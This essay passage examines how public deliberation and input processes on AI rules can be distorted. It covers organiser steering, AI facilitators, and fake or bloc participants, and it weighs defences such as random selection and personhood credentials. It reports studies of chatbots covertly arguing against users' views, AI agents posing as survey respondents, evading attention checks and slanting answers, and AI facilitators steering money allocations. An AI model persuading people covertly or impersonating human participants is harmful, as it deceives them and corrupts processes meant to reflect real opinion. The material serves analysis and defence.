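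The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) quotes a warning that as a group moves towards an extreme, its members become more reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging consensus. Status also affects who has influence. *Speech as a Form of Participation*, a book chapter by the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg, reports that women speak substantially less than men in most mixed groups, and that speaking less makes people seem less influential. Women and men with the same preferences can therefore have different amounts of influence.

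Well-run discussions seem to avoid the worst of this. The best evidence comes from *Deliberative Polls*, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, talk in moderated small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three kinds of damage in 21 of these polls:

- *Homogenisation*: opinions within a group become more alike.
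- *Polarisation*: the group's average moves towards the extreme it was already nearer to.
- *Domination*: the average moves towards the views of the more advantaged members.

Across 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, none of the three distortions was routine or strong. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu also uses data to argue that deliberation need not be unequal.

One large event even reduced polarisation. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, examined a long weekend at which more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after, and a control group answered the same questions without attending. Political Science Now's *Partisan polarization is alive and well but is it insurmountable?* says the researchers attribute the reduction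 to balanced information and personal contact with people who disagreed. But participants eventually went back to their old views, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), although they remained more likely to take part in civic life.

A Deliberative Poll puts less pressure on people than an assembly does, because its participants never have to agree on anything and moderators may not take a show of hands. Members of an assembly must produce a joint text, so a lone objector delays the whole group. The reassuring results therefore apply best to private surveys taken after a discussion, and less well to negotiations over wording late in an assembly.

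Simple rules can provide some of the protection. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that more than 30,000 people have used, usually in groups of 8 to 15. Software replaces the human moderator. It runs a speaking queue, cuts off long monologues and privately encourages quiet participants to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument the group has neglected. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to this platform, a video call with a human moderator, or an in-person meeting with a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three, so the moderators probably didn't cause the shifts, but the trial can't rule out a slant in something all the groups shared, such as the briefings.

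### Steering by organisers and experts

The climate convention's governance committee divided the work into five themes: housing, work, transport, food and consumption. These are all about how people use energy, so nobody had to persuade members to avoid the question of how France should produce it, including the future of nuclear power, and the convention hardly discussed it.

The committee also chose most of the speakers, often without explaining why. It did not always distinguish academics from advocates, and speakers usually took turns without challenging one another's evidence. Giraudet and colleagues saw experts push for some measures and dismiss others, and facilitators did not always step in. One of the committee's chairs spoke as an expert, and a guarantor, whose job was to protect the fairness of the process, gave members personal opinions on some measures.

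In a survey at the last session, 92% of the 65 members who replied named outside experts as one of their most important sources, and 74% named the convention's technical advisers. Members mostly said that these people had helped them clarify ideas they already had. This is only partly reassuring, because people are poor judges of where their ideas came from and more than half of the members did not reply.

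The voting rules also influenced members, who learned them only a few hours before the votes began. They had to accept or reject proposals in 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each, and many complained that they wanted to vote on each measure separately. They approved 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85% support.

A block can pass even if most of the panel dislikes each measure in it. Suppose a block has three measures, and each third of the panel badly wants a different one and mildly dislikes the other two. Each measure would lose by two to one in a separate vote, but the block could pass unanimously because everyone gets the measure they care about most.

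Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers strongly framed the debate but left members free to choose. In support of this, the members refused most referendums even though prominent organisers had encouraged them to say yes. The members' proposals for lower speed limits and tighter rules for the food industry were also far from what most experts had suggested. But their measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected expert views. No second convention worked from a different agenda, so nobody can say how different the list would have been under one.

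In France's convention on the end of life, a small minority of members tried to undermine the process from inside and took their complaints to sceptical media. The convention's four guarantors discuss this in *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens' Convention* (Reuchamps, Reber and colleagues, 2024). They believe the convention withstood it, but warn that longer processes give such alliances more time to form.

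The guarantors' lesson about voting is more useful to organisers. After a majority favoured allowing assisted dying, the convention voted on the conditions for it. Opponents could sometimes abstain, skip the vote or choose "opposed to assisted dying", and the guarantors found the results hard or impossible to interpret. An opponent who votes for strict conditions may want to limit the damage, but the count can easily make this look like support for assisted dying. The guarantors recommend holding fewer votes and letting members discuss the wording of the questions. They also want the governance committee to make strategic decisions at some distance from the facilitators, who run the sessions and have to decide quickly.

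Organisers can also influence members by telling them how much influence they have. Landemore, who sat on that committee, told Democracy Technologies that speakers on the first weekend kept repeating that the members were only one voice among many and had no power to decide. She thought then that the convention would have very little influence, though she later concluded that it had some. The speakers may have wanted to avoid repeating the broken promises of the climate convention, but their message also implies that an unpopular proposal isn't worth fighting for.

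### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Assembly members and survey participants increasingly have access to chatbots, and organisers have begun to use AI in the process itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on how such systems can change political opinions. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models in a conversation meant to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after.

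In the last of the three experiments, the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Talking to AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by AI.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a member may leave such a conversation feeling well informed while believing several false claims.

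These experiments paid people to discuss politics with a model that was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 American users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

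| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support on a yes-or-no version | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden campaign failed largely because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten of its targets never encountered it, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Even people who did encounter it changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. The targets also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

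This is more reassuring for elections than for assemblies. Unlike the people the hidden campaign targeted, assembly members have to spend hours on one subject and have good reason to ask a chatbot about it. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with their chatbot, which they had in some cases told to present social media positively. That produced a shift of 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, long enough to cover the gap between many assemblies' sessions.

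A company that wanted to influence an assembly would still have to give its model such an instruction, and there is no evidence that any company has. But tests of AI facilitators show that a model can influence a group without one.

### AI facilitators and summarisers

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people had five minutes to discuss by text how to divide real money among three charities. The 879 participants had $7,200 to give away. Each group did this three times, with different charities in each round. In the first experiment, a different AI model facilitated each round, with a short instruction to help the group reach agreement. In the second, one round had no facilitator, and in the other two the AI either summarised the discussion or stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing too soon.

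The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed where some of the money went. In the second experiment, the Global Fund for Women's share was lower than in rounds without a facilitator, by 5.5 percentage points with the facilitator that looked for problems and by 3.8 points with the one that summarised. The transcripts suggest this happened because a facilitator summarising the discussion often repeated someone's unusual proposal, which then became a starting point for everyone. This analysis was unplanned, so the exact figures need confirming. The study also had no human facilitators for comparison, and they may well have the same effect when they summarise discussions.

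Participants still liked the AI facilitators, and many said that they made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts don't support this. Without a facilitator, the three members took 15 turns in total, and a typical member was only about 1.5 turns away from an equal share. With one, they took 14 turns, and the inequality hardly changed. Participants would have rated these facilitators well in a satisfaction survey, but the survey would not have detected the facilitators' effect on the money.

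An AI mediator can also write the group's position. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine asks each participant for a written opinion, drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and returns the one it predicts will win. Participants criticise that statement, and the system produces a revised version in the same way. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants endorsed the system's statements more than human mediators' statements, and were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight.

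Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the system, count the smaller division as a success. Luskin and colleagues would have had to ask whether it was homogenisation. Both could be right, because measured division can fall by the same amount whether people understand each other better or have given up arguing.

Summaries tend to err in the other direction. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions Americans wrote on ten public questions. On a tariff question, the summaries scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for representing people who considered their own view unusual than for representing everyone else. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002. The scores came from a model trained on human ratings that agreed with people only moderately well (a correlation of 0.48), so the direction of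 the bias is more certain than its size. The test did not cover planted text meant to trick the summariser, which is a separate danger.

The choice of source material can distort an AI summary. The French company make.org built an AI tool that answers questions about the end-of-life convention. Landemore complained that it mostly repeated the experts because the organisers had filmed the plenary sessions but not the members' small-group discussions.

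AI can also widen a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments two, five and eight minutes into ten-minute chats about AI in healthcare. The bot increased the range of arguments covered, even when participants knew it was an AI. Organisers can therefore disclose such a tool and still benefit from it, but they need to check who decides which arguments are "missing".

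### Sponsors who choose the questions

A sponsor that never speaks to participants can still influence the result by deciding what to ask and what to do with the answers. OpenAI did both in its 2025 exercise. It chose the prompts in advance and generated the answers that participants ranked, and nobody could add a prompt. In Anthropic's exercise with CIP, by contrast, participants could put their own statements to a vote.

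OpenAI gives practical reasons for this. Participants would otherwise have had to read and comment on the whole Model Spec, and concrete examples produced detailed reasoning that staff could compare with the spec's principles. OpenAI says it made the final decisions itself because participants judged answers one at a time, without weighing one principle against another. Someone might approve of an erotic story, for instance, without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes.

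These are reasonable arguments against adopting every popular answer automatically, but they don't justify letting the company choose both the questions and the changes. Landemore and Tang's objection to laboratories that set their own safety thresholds also applies here, because outsiders have little reason to trust a test written by the company being tested. OpenAI concedes part of this when it lists the effect of its chosen prompts as a limitation and says that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

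The choice of prompts can also change the headline result of about 80% agreement with OpenAI's existing rules. Suppose, for illustration, that participants agreed 90% of the time on easy prompts and 60% on contested ones. Overall agreement would be 80% if a third of the prompts were contested, 87% if a tenth were, and 75% if half were, without any participant changing an answer.

Selective adoption is harder for outsiders to judge when proposals are rejected quietly. Macron openly rejected three of the climate convention's 149 proposals and gave reasons, but most of the later weakening happened in the drafting of the bill, where it took experts to spot it. One useful safeguard was that the convention's members met again to grade the government's response, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 counted ballots gave zeros regardless of what the government had done, but even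 without them the average would have been only about 4.2. An AI company could also bring participants back and show them which proposals it had accepted, changed or refused.

### Telling learning from steering

Evaluators should have members vote privately before the first session and again at the end. If a public vote in between differs sharply from the final private vote, members were probably going along with the group. A control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues describe a design that needs no separate control group, because two groups discuss different topics and each serves as the control for the other. Everyone in both groups has volunteered for a discussion, so differences between volunteers and non-volunteers don't distort the comparison.

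Private votes can show that opinions changed, but not why. A lasting change isn't proof of learning either, since more than a third of the effect of deliberate AI persuasion remained after a month, while the moderation after the American weekend faded. A short factual quiz before and after is more informative, because people who have learned should get more answers right, while people who were misled may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Opponents of a proposal should help write the quiz so that it doesn't test only the facts that favour one side.

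Balanced briefings need more than equal time for each side. Organisers can ask both sides to approve the text, let speakers challenge one another, and give members a real right to call their own witnesses. They can also randomise the order of speakers across groups. If groups that heard the industry's expert first end up more favourable to the industry, the order influenced their views.

Organisers can test facilitators in the same way, by assigning them to groups at random and comparing the results, but small panels make the test weak. If half of a 40-member panel works with one facilitator and half with another, and opinion is evenly split, the two halves' support for a proposal must differ by about 31 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap must be about 16 points in a panel of 150 and 6 points in an online exercise with 1,000 people. The real thresholds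 are higher, because members of a group influence one another. Organisers can therefore detect only gross steering from one assembly, and would have to combine results from many to detect subtler steering.

Tests of AI tools also need the right comparison. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) randomly assigned people to reflect with an AI, reflect without one or watch an irrelevant video before a group discussion. The group that reflected without AI separates the effect of the AI from the effect of stopping to think. Transcripts can add detail about who influenced whom. Kim's *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (2025) analysed 9,810 speeches by 664 people in 116 online groups, more than observers could follow by ear. However, recording everyone creates a file that could expose members who spoke freely.

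Someone other than the organisers has to look at all this evidence. The guarantors of the end-of-life convention were independent of its governance committee, but the president of the CESE, which ran the convention, had appointed them. An outside body could appoint guarantors instead and bar them from giving opinions on the proposals. An AI facilitator is easier to oversee than a human in one respect, because overseers can keep every message it sends and run the same discussion past it again. Velez and colleagues recommend regular audits of this kind for public chatbots, to detect when the slant of a model's answers to the same question changes. For an exercise like OpenAI's, the outside body could also draw prompts at random from real user questions and publish the agreement rate on those beside the rate on the company's own prompts.

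## Fake participants and coordinated campaigns

An attacker may find it easier to invent participants than to frighten or persuade real ones. A *fake* is an answer from software, from someone posing as another person, or from someone who answers more than once. Fakes are mostly a problem for online processes, and they have more influence on the result as real people drop out.

### How dropout makes fakes more powerful

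Suppose 1,000 real people answer a question, 520 for a proposal and 480 against. Forty fake participants answering against it produce a tie, and a 41st reverses the majority. Each supporter driven away by threats reduces the number of fakes needed by one, so if 40 supporters leave, the real answers are tied at 480 each and a single fake decides the result.

Ordinary dropout also helps the attacker, because it shrinks the lead in headcount even when both sides leave at the same rate. The last two rows of the table show the earlier 60–40 panel enlarged to 1,000 people.

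| Real answers | For | Against | Fakes needed to reverse the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 520 | 480 | 41 |
| Half of each side leaves | 260 | 240 | 21 |
| 40 supporters leave | 480 | 480 | 1 |
| Everyone answers, 60–40 majority | 600 | 400 | 201 |
| 40% of supporters and 10% of opponents leave | 360 | 360 | 1 |

The usual repairs for dropout can increase the influence of fake participants. If weighting counts each remaining younger person twice, a fake who claims to be young also counts twice. If organisers recruit replacements online, a fake can claim whatever age and region the sample lacks, and the final report will show a full and balanced group.

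Fake participants may also cause real ones to drop out. Ruhr University Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* summarises a warning in the journal *Science* about "synthetic consensus", in which many AI-run accounts create the impression that everyone agrees. People in Morales and Samahita's naming experiment became slightly less willing to speak when few others seemed willing. Many fake posts before a vote might therefore silence a few real dissenters, so the attacker would need fewer fake votes.

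### Tests of a synthetic respondent

A *synthetic respondent* is an AI program that answers a survey while posing as a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested one on 20 of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. The checks included instructions to follow, passages to read and a reasoning problem. The program attempted each check 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials (99.8% correct).

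It also avoided traps meant for machines. It never claimed an impossible experience, such as visiting the moon, and it declined 98% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Its answers were consistent with each other, so a persona with a higher income reported a higher rent. When Westwood instructed it to favour one political party, it slanted its opinions of the president and the parties but still reported its persona's own party affiliation, so a researcher looking for a suspicious surplus of one party's voters would have found none.

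Westwood then calculated how many such answers could have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put that candidate's lead outside the margin of error.

Nobody added fake participants to these polls, and the small numbers mainly reflect how close the race was. A real attacker would also need accounts with the polling company and an invitation to the right survey. Westwood acknowledges both obstacles and thinks polls that contact people at random addresses or phone numbers are probably immune.

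### The dispute over how common they are

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey once someone sends it there. Lasting on a commercial platform is harder, because companies such as Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies, track each account's devices and answers over time. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the program's code, so others cannot check the results. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company.

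Some of the same people tried to measure the problem. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms. Their software flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and at most 1% on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were flagged, compared with about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from older, scripted bots. Chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures.

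Prolific funded this study, built the detection software and employs two of the authors, including Gordon. In a trial, the software caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cites this result in an open letter, *AI agent debate*, which questions whether the problem is as widespread as people fear. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, so the trial is weak evidence that the software would catch a program designed to evade it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that Prolific has not let outside researchers examine the software. Others cannot inspect either side's tool, so they have to trust what each side reports about it.

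The best later measurement is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), which has no authors at Prolific. The team first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often real humans fail. They kept the five tests that humans rarely failed and ordinary AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of participants on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other online platforms, and 41% on MTurk.

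These figures are higher than those of Gordon and colleagues, but a failed test does not prove that an AI agent answered, because people who paste text or look up answers can also fail. Prolific's 6% was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. In both studies, MTurk did much worse than the other platforms, so the choice of platform matters a lot.

Zhang and colleagues also found that suspect answers changed the result of a question about AI. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did (2.47 against 1.04). MTurk respondents at first seemed significantly more tolerant of the practice than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed those who had failed. A public input process on how AI should behave could pick up the same bias without anyone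 intending to manipulate it.

One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that none of them caught, although it did not attempt one test, a standard check for bots. Each run cost $6.23, while participants received $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use such an agent to earn money from surveys. That cost is less of a deterrent to an attacker who wants to change the result. Running the 41 fakes in the first example would cost about $255, plus whatever the accounts cost. Prevalence studies mostly count people who want the payment, so today's low rates are little evidence of what a company or government would do when a particular vote mattered to it.

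### Real participants who ask a chatbot

Real people can also use a chatbot for individual answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 studies they had completed. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it to help with a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved such help. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a platform that could identify and exclude them would remove most assisted submissions.

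More than half of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes or preferences. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. The true rate of assistance could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues did not observe.

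Written answers may be more exposed. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they used AI. The risk matters for an exercise like OpenAI's, which relied on written answers. If many participants ask the same chatbot, the company may collect the chatbot's answers instead of people's own views.

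### Floods of comments

A government consultation that anyone can answer is easier to flood than a survey with invited participants. In 2017, the US communications regulator invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018), bots submitted comments under the names of dead people, and other comments used living people's names without permission.

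The clearest figures come from Britain, where the health department asked the public in 2023 about restrictions on disposable vapes, among other measures. The department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of all responses opposed the restrictions, while 79.6% of the valid ones supported them. By these figures, roughly 16,500 fake responses would have been enough to reverse the majority, less than a fifth of the number attributed to bots.

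The attack was crude. Almost all the fake responses answered the same three multiple-choice questions, and the department said such responses often came at high speed from a few internet addresses. The department removed the fake responses, and the ban went ahead. The Guardian described the bots as AI, but the study does not say what technology produced them or who was responsible.

The department did not disclose its detection methods and refused to release the data that researchers needed to check its classification. The classification may well have been right, but a sponsor that can discard three-quarters of the answers without an outside check could also discard sincere ones. An independent auditor could confidentially examine a sample of the deleted responses.

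A case in California is harder to classify. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted on fees to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times report, the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them.

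Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were fake, and the agency drew no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the messages may have been genuine. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI. The board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5, and agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge the rules in court, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), which carried a press release from campaigners. (*Astroturfing* means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion.)

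Large volumes of submissions can come from real people with real complaints. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, reports that a British Labour Party official told The Guardian that AI had helped produce half of the emails the party received. In Ireland, the office that handles appeals over environmental information stopped accepting them by email after it received long, error-filled AI submissions. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes staff who feared that compulsory web forms would create accessibility problems, and the office still accepts appeals by post. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals. Its problem was the time it took to read what real people had sent, and a public input process with thousands of written answers could have the same problem.

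### Real people with someone else's words

Organised groups have long given supporters text to send. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, as Bot Mutiny notes. Officials can usually recognise identical letters and count them separately, but AI can now write a different letter for each supporter.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which a central organiser chooses the message, software rewrites it in each participant's style, and real people post it from their own accounts. Every participant would pass an identity check, but the audience is still deceived, because thousands of opinions that look independent come from one source.

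One defence of the practice is that companies and wealthy campaigners already have professional writers. Kunst and colleagues consider whether shared tools might let ordinary citizens pool their influence, much as a union does. The opposing view is that participants end up repeating what they are told to say by a source the public can't see. Both can be true of the same campaign, since some people will have read and agreed with their message while others just pressed a button. Kunst and colleagues show that companies sell such tools and that political clients have used some of them, but their paper is conceptual and does not measure how much the tools change opinion.

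Organisers of a public input process can limit the influence of organised groups by selecting participants at random, without having to judge whose opinion is sincere. Kunst and colleagues imagine an app that sends instructions to 5,000 phones. If all 5,000 users joined an open online vote alongside 20,000 other people, they would make up a fifth of the voters. In a country with 250 million adults, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

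Organisers can also count people instead of messages, so that 500 versions of one demand from one person have no more weight than one. Removing duplicates, as Anthropic and CIP's moderators did, won't catch versions that AI has reworded. Kunst and colleagues want the law to treat the companies behind these tools like political committees and require them to disclose who is directing a campaign. That would help the public judge a flood of comments without restricting what citizens may say.

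### What each defence stops, and whom it excludes

| Defence | What it stops | What it lets through | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to random addresses, then meetings in person | Software and uninvited campaigners | Members who repeat a campaign's text | People without a fixed address, free time or the confidence to be seen |
| A closed panel that a survey company recruits | Accounts created for one survey | Older accounts that pass to someone else | Everyone the company never invited |
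| Tests for AI | Simple bots and most AI agents | Agents built to pass the tests | Real people who fail by mistake |
| Entry fees | Cheap mass submissions | Rich campaigns | People who can't or won't pay |
| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | Paid impersonators, coordinated real people | People without documents or afraid to show them |
| Personhood credentials | One person with many accounts | Borrowed, sold or coerced credentials | People without a suitable phone or access to an issuer |

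Recruiting by post and meeting in person is the strongest of these methods, because a fake participant has to receive an invitation, be selected by lottery and turn up. However, an assembly holds only a few dozen people, and they are all visible to one another.

A survey company can also recruit an online panel by letter, as Ipsos did for its vaccination surveys. This keeps out uninvited bots and allows larger samples. Panels that anyone can join need other checks, but most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026).

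Tests that detect AI participants are cheap but wrongly flag some people. If organisers removed everyone flagged, a false-positive rate of 2.4% would exclude about 24 of every 1,000 genuine participants. This could skew the results if one side of an issue lost more people than the other. Some tests hide instructions in text that only a machine should read, but a blind participant may hear them through a screen reader and be wrongly flagged. Instead of removing flagged people, organisers can ask them to confirm their answers another way.

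The Irish appeals office charges €50 for each appeal. The same fee would have cost the senders of the vaping bots about €4.5 million. It would also have cost the genuine respondents €1.4 million in total, and most would presumably not have responded.

Identity checks make it harder to run many accounts. Verasight's *Solving the Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* describes how one survey company requires members to have a phone number from a major US carrier and details that match public records, such as voter registration or car ownership. Members must also keep answering from the place where they signed up. These checks would stop most fake participants, but they are hardest for people who have recently moved, don't drive or aren't registered to vote to pass. Someone who has fled a violent partner may fail all of them for good reasons.

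Even strict checks can't stop a real person from answering as someone else. *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys* cites 2025 US federal indictments over schemes that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers.

Organisers can also phone a random sample of participants afterwards. If 41 of 1,041 answers are fake, about 75 calls give a 95% chance of reaching at least one fake account, although the person who picks up may have prepared a cover story. The calls require a list of participants' phone numbers, and frightened participants may not want to provide theirs.

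### Verifying people without exposing them

An identity check can produce the result an attacker wants by driving away real participants. Suppose that in the first example, a passport requirement blocks all 41 fake participants, but 42 of the 520 supporters refuse to comply because they fear a leak. The majority still loses, 478 to 480. Such refusals are a realistic risk, since some members of Ireland's constitutional convention agreed to join only if they could stay anonymous.

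Organisers can reduce the risk of participants being linked to their answers by splitting the information between two bodies. One checks identities and gives each person a one-time code, and the other collects the answers with the codes but no names. Participants then have to trust the two bodies not to combine their files, and a court or government may be able to force the bodies to do so.

A *personhood credential* removes much of the need for that trust. It is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential. In a typical design:

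1. An issuer, such as a public office, checks that the applicant is a real person without an existing credential. The applicant's phone then stores a secret code that the issuer has certified without seeing it.
2. When the person joins a public input process, the phone proves that it holds a certified code without revealing which one.
3. The phone also turns the code and the name of the process into a pseudonym. A second attempt by the same person produces the same pseudonym, so the organiser can reject it. Another process would receive a different pseudonym, and nobody could link the two.

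The organiser learns that a distinct person has answered but not who, and the issuer does not learn where the person used the credential. This resolves the conflict for someone who fears that the organiser's files will leak their name. It works best when many people carry credentials for everyday purposes, because holding one then doesn't suggest that someone took part. If people get a credential only to take part in one controversial vote, the issuer's records identify the likely participants.

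Quotas bring back some of the risk of exposing participants. To balance a sample, the organiser needs each person's age, gender and region, which together may identify someone. IP addresses can identify people too.

A credential also can't show who controls the phone. Holders can sell access, let an AI program answer for them or vote under an employer's orders. A credential only limits each buyer or bully to one answer per person under their control.

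Random selection makes that limit much more effective. Suppose a million people hold credentials and sincere opinion is split 52 to 48. If 1,000 people answer an open vote, an attacker who controls 41 other credentials can reverse the result. If the organisers instead draw participants by lot and everyone selected answers, the attacker has to control about 38,500 of the million credentials, because most of the attacker's credentials won't be selected.

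Nonresponse weakens this protection. If only 7% of real people accept the invitation but the attacker accepts every invitation it receives, it needs about 2,800 credentials. If fear lowers real people's acceptance to 5%, it needs about 2,000. Organisers who persuade more frightened people to answer therefore also increase the number of credentials an attacker needs.

The credential issuer may be the hardest part of a global process to secure. A government that dislikes the likely verdict could issue credentials to people who don't exist, and outsiders would have to detect this by comparing the number of credentials with the population. In the example with 7% acceptance, the attacker needed 0.28% of all credentials. In a country with 50 million adults, that would be about 140,000 invented people, which is within the error of an ordinary census.

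## How a small group can change the final principles

How many fake or missing participants it takes to change a result depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns everyone's answers into one score or list. Under some rules a single participant can outweigh 16 others, while other rules give the same result even if nearly half the group changes its answers.

### Means and medians

Suppose 17 people rate a criterion for a good chatbot answer on OpenAI's scale from −10 to +10, and all of them give it +4. If an attacker changes five of the ratings to −10, the mean falls from 4 to −0.1, and the criterion becomes something the model should avoid. The median, the middle rating when all 17 are in order, stays at 4 unless the attacker changes at least nine.

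Statisticians describe this difference with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of answers that an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. On a scale without limits, one extreme answer can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is a single answer. The median's breakdown point is about half of the answers. A fixed scale limits the damage to the mean. One person in a group of 17 can then move it by at most 20/17, or about 1.2 points.

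A high breakdown point doesn't make a rule stable when opinion is divided. If nine people rate the criterion +6 and eight rate it −6, the median is +6. If one supporter leaves, the median drops to 0, halfway between the two middle answers. If one supporter instead switches to −6 out of fear, the median becomes −6, while the mean moves only from 0.35 to −0.35. A minority of attackers can't push the median outside the range of sincere answers, but in a divided group that range can cover most of the scale.

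The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025, *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*). Someone whose real rating is +3 can pull up a mean of 1 by answering +10. If the median is 1, answering +10 has the same effect as answering +3, because both are above it. This argument assumes that people always prefer a result closer to their own view, and it applies to one question at a time. The protection can disappear when a group has to settle several questions together.

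### How OpenAI's CoVal dataset weighs criteria

CoVal, the dataset OpenAI released in January 2026, uses neither a plain mean nor a median. When a chatbot response meets a criterion, the criterion adds this amount to the response's score:

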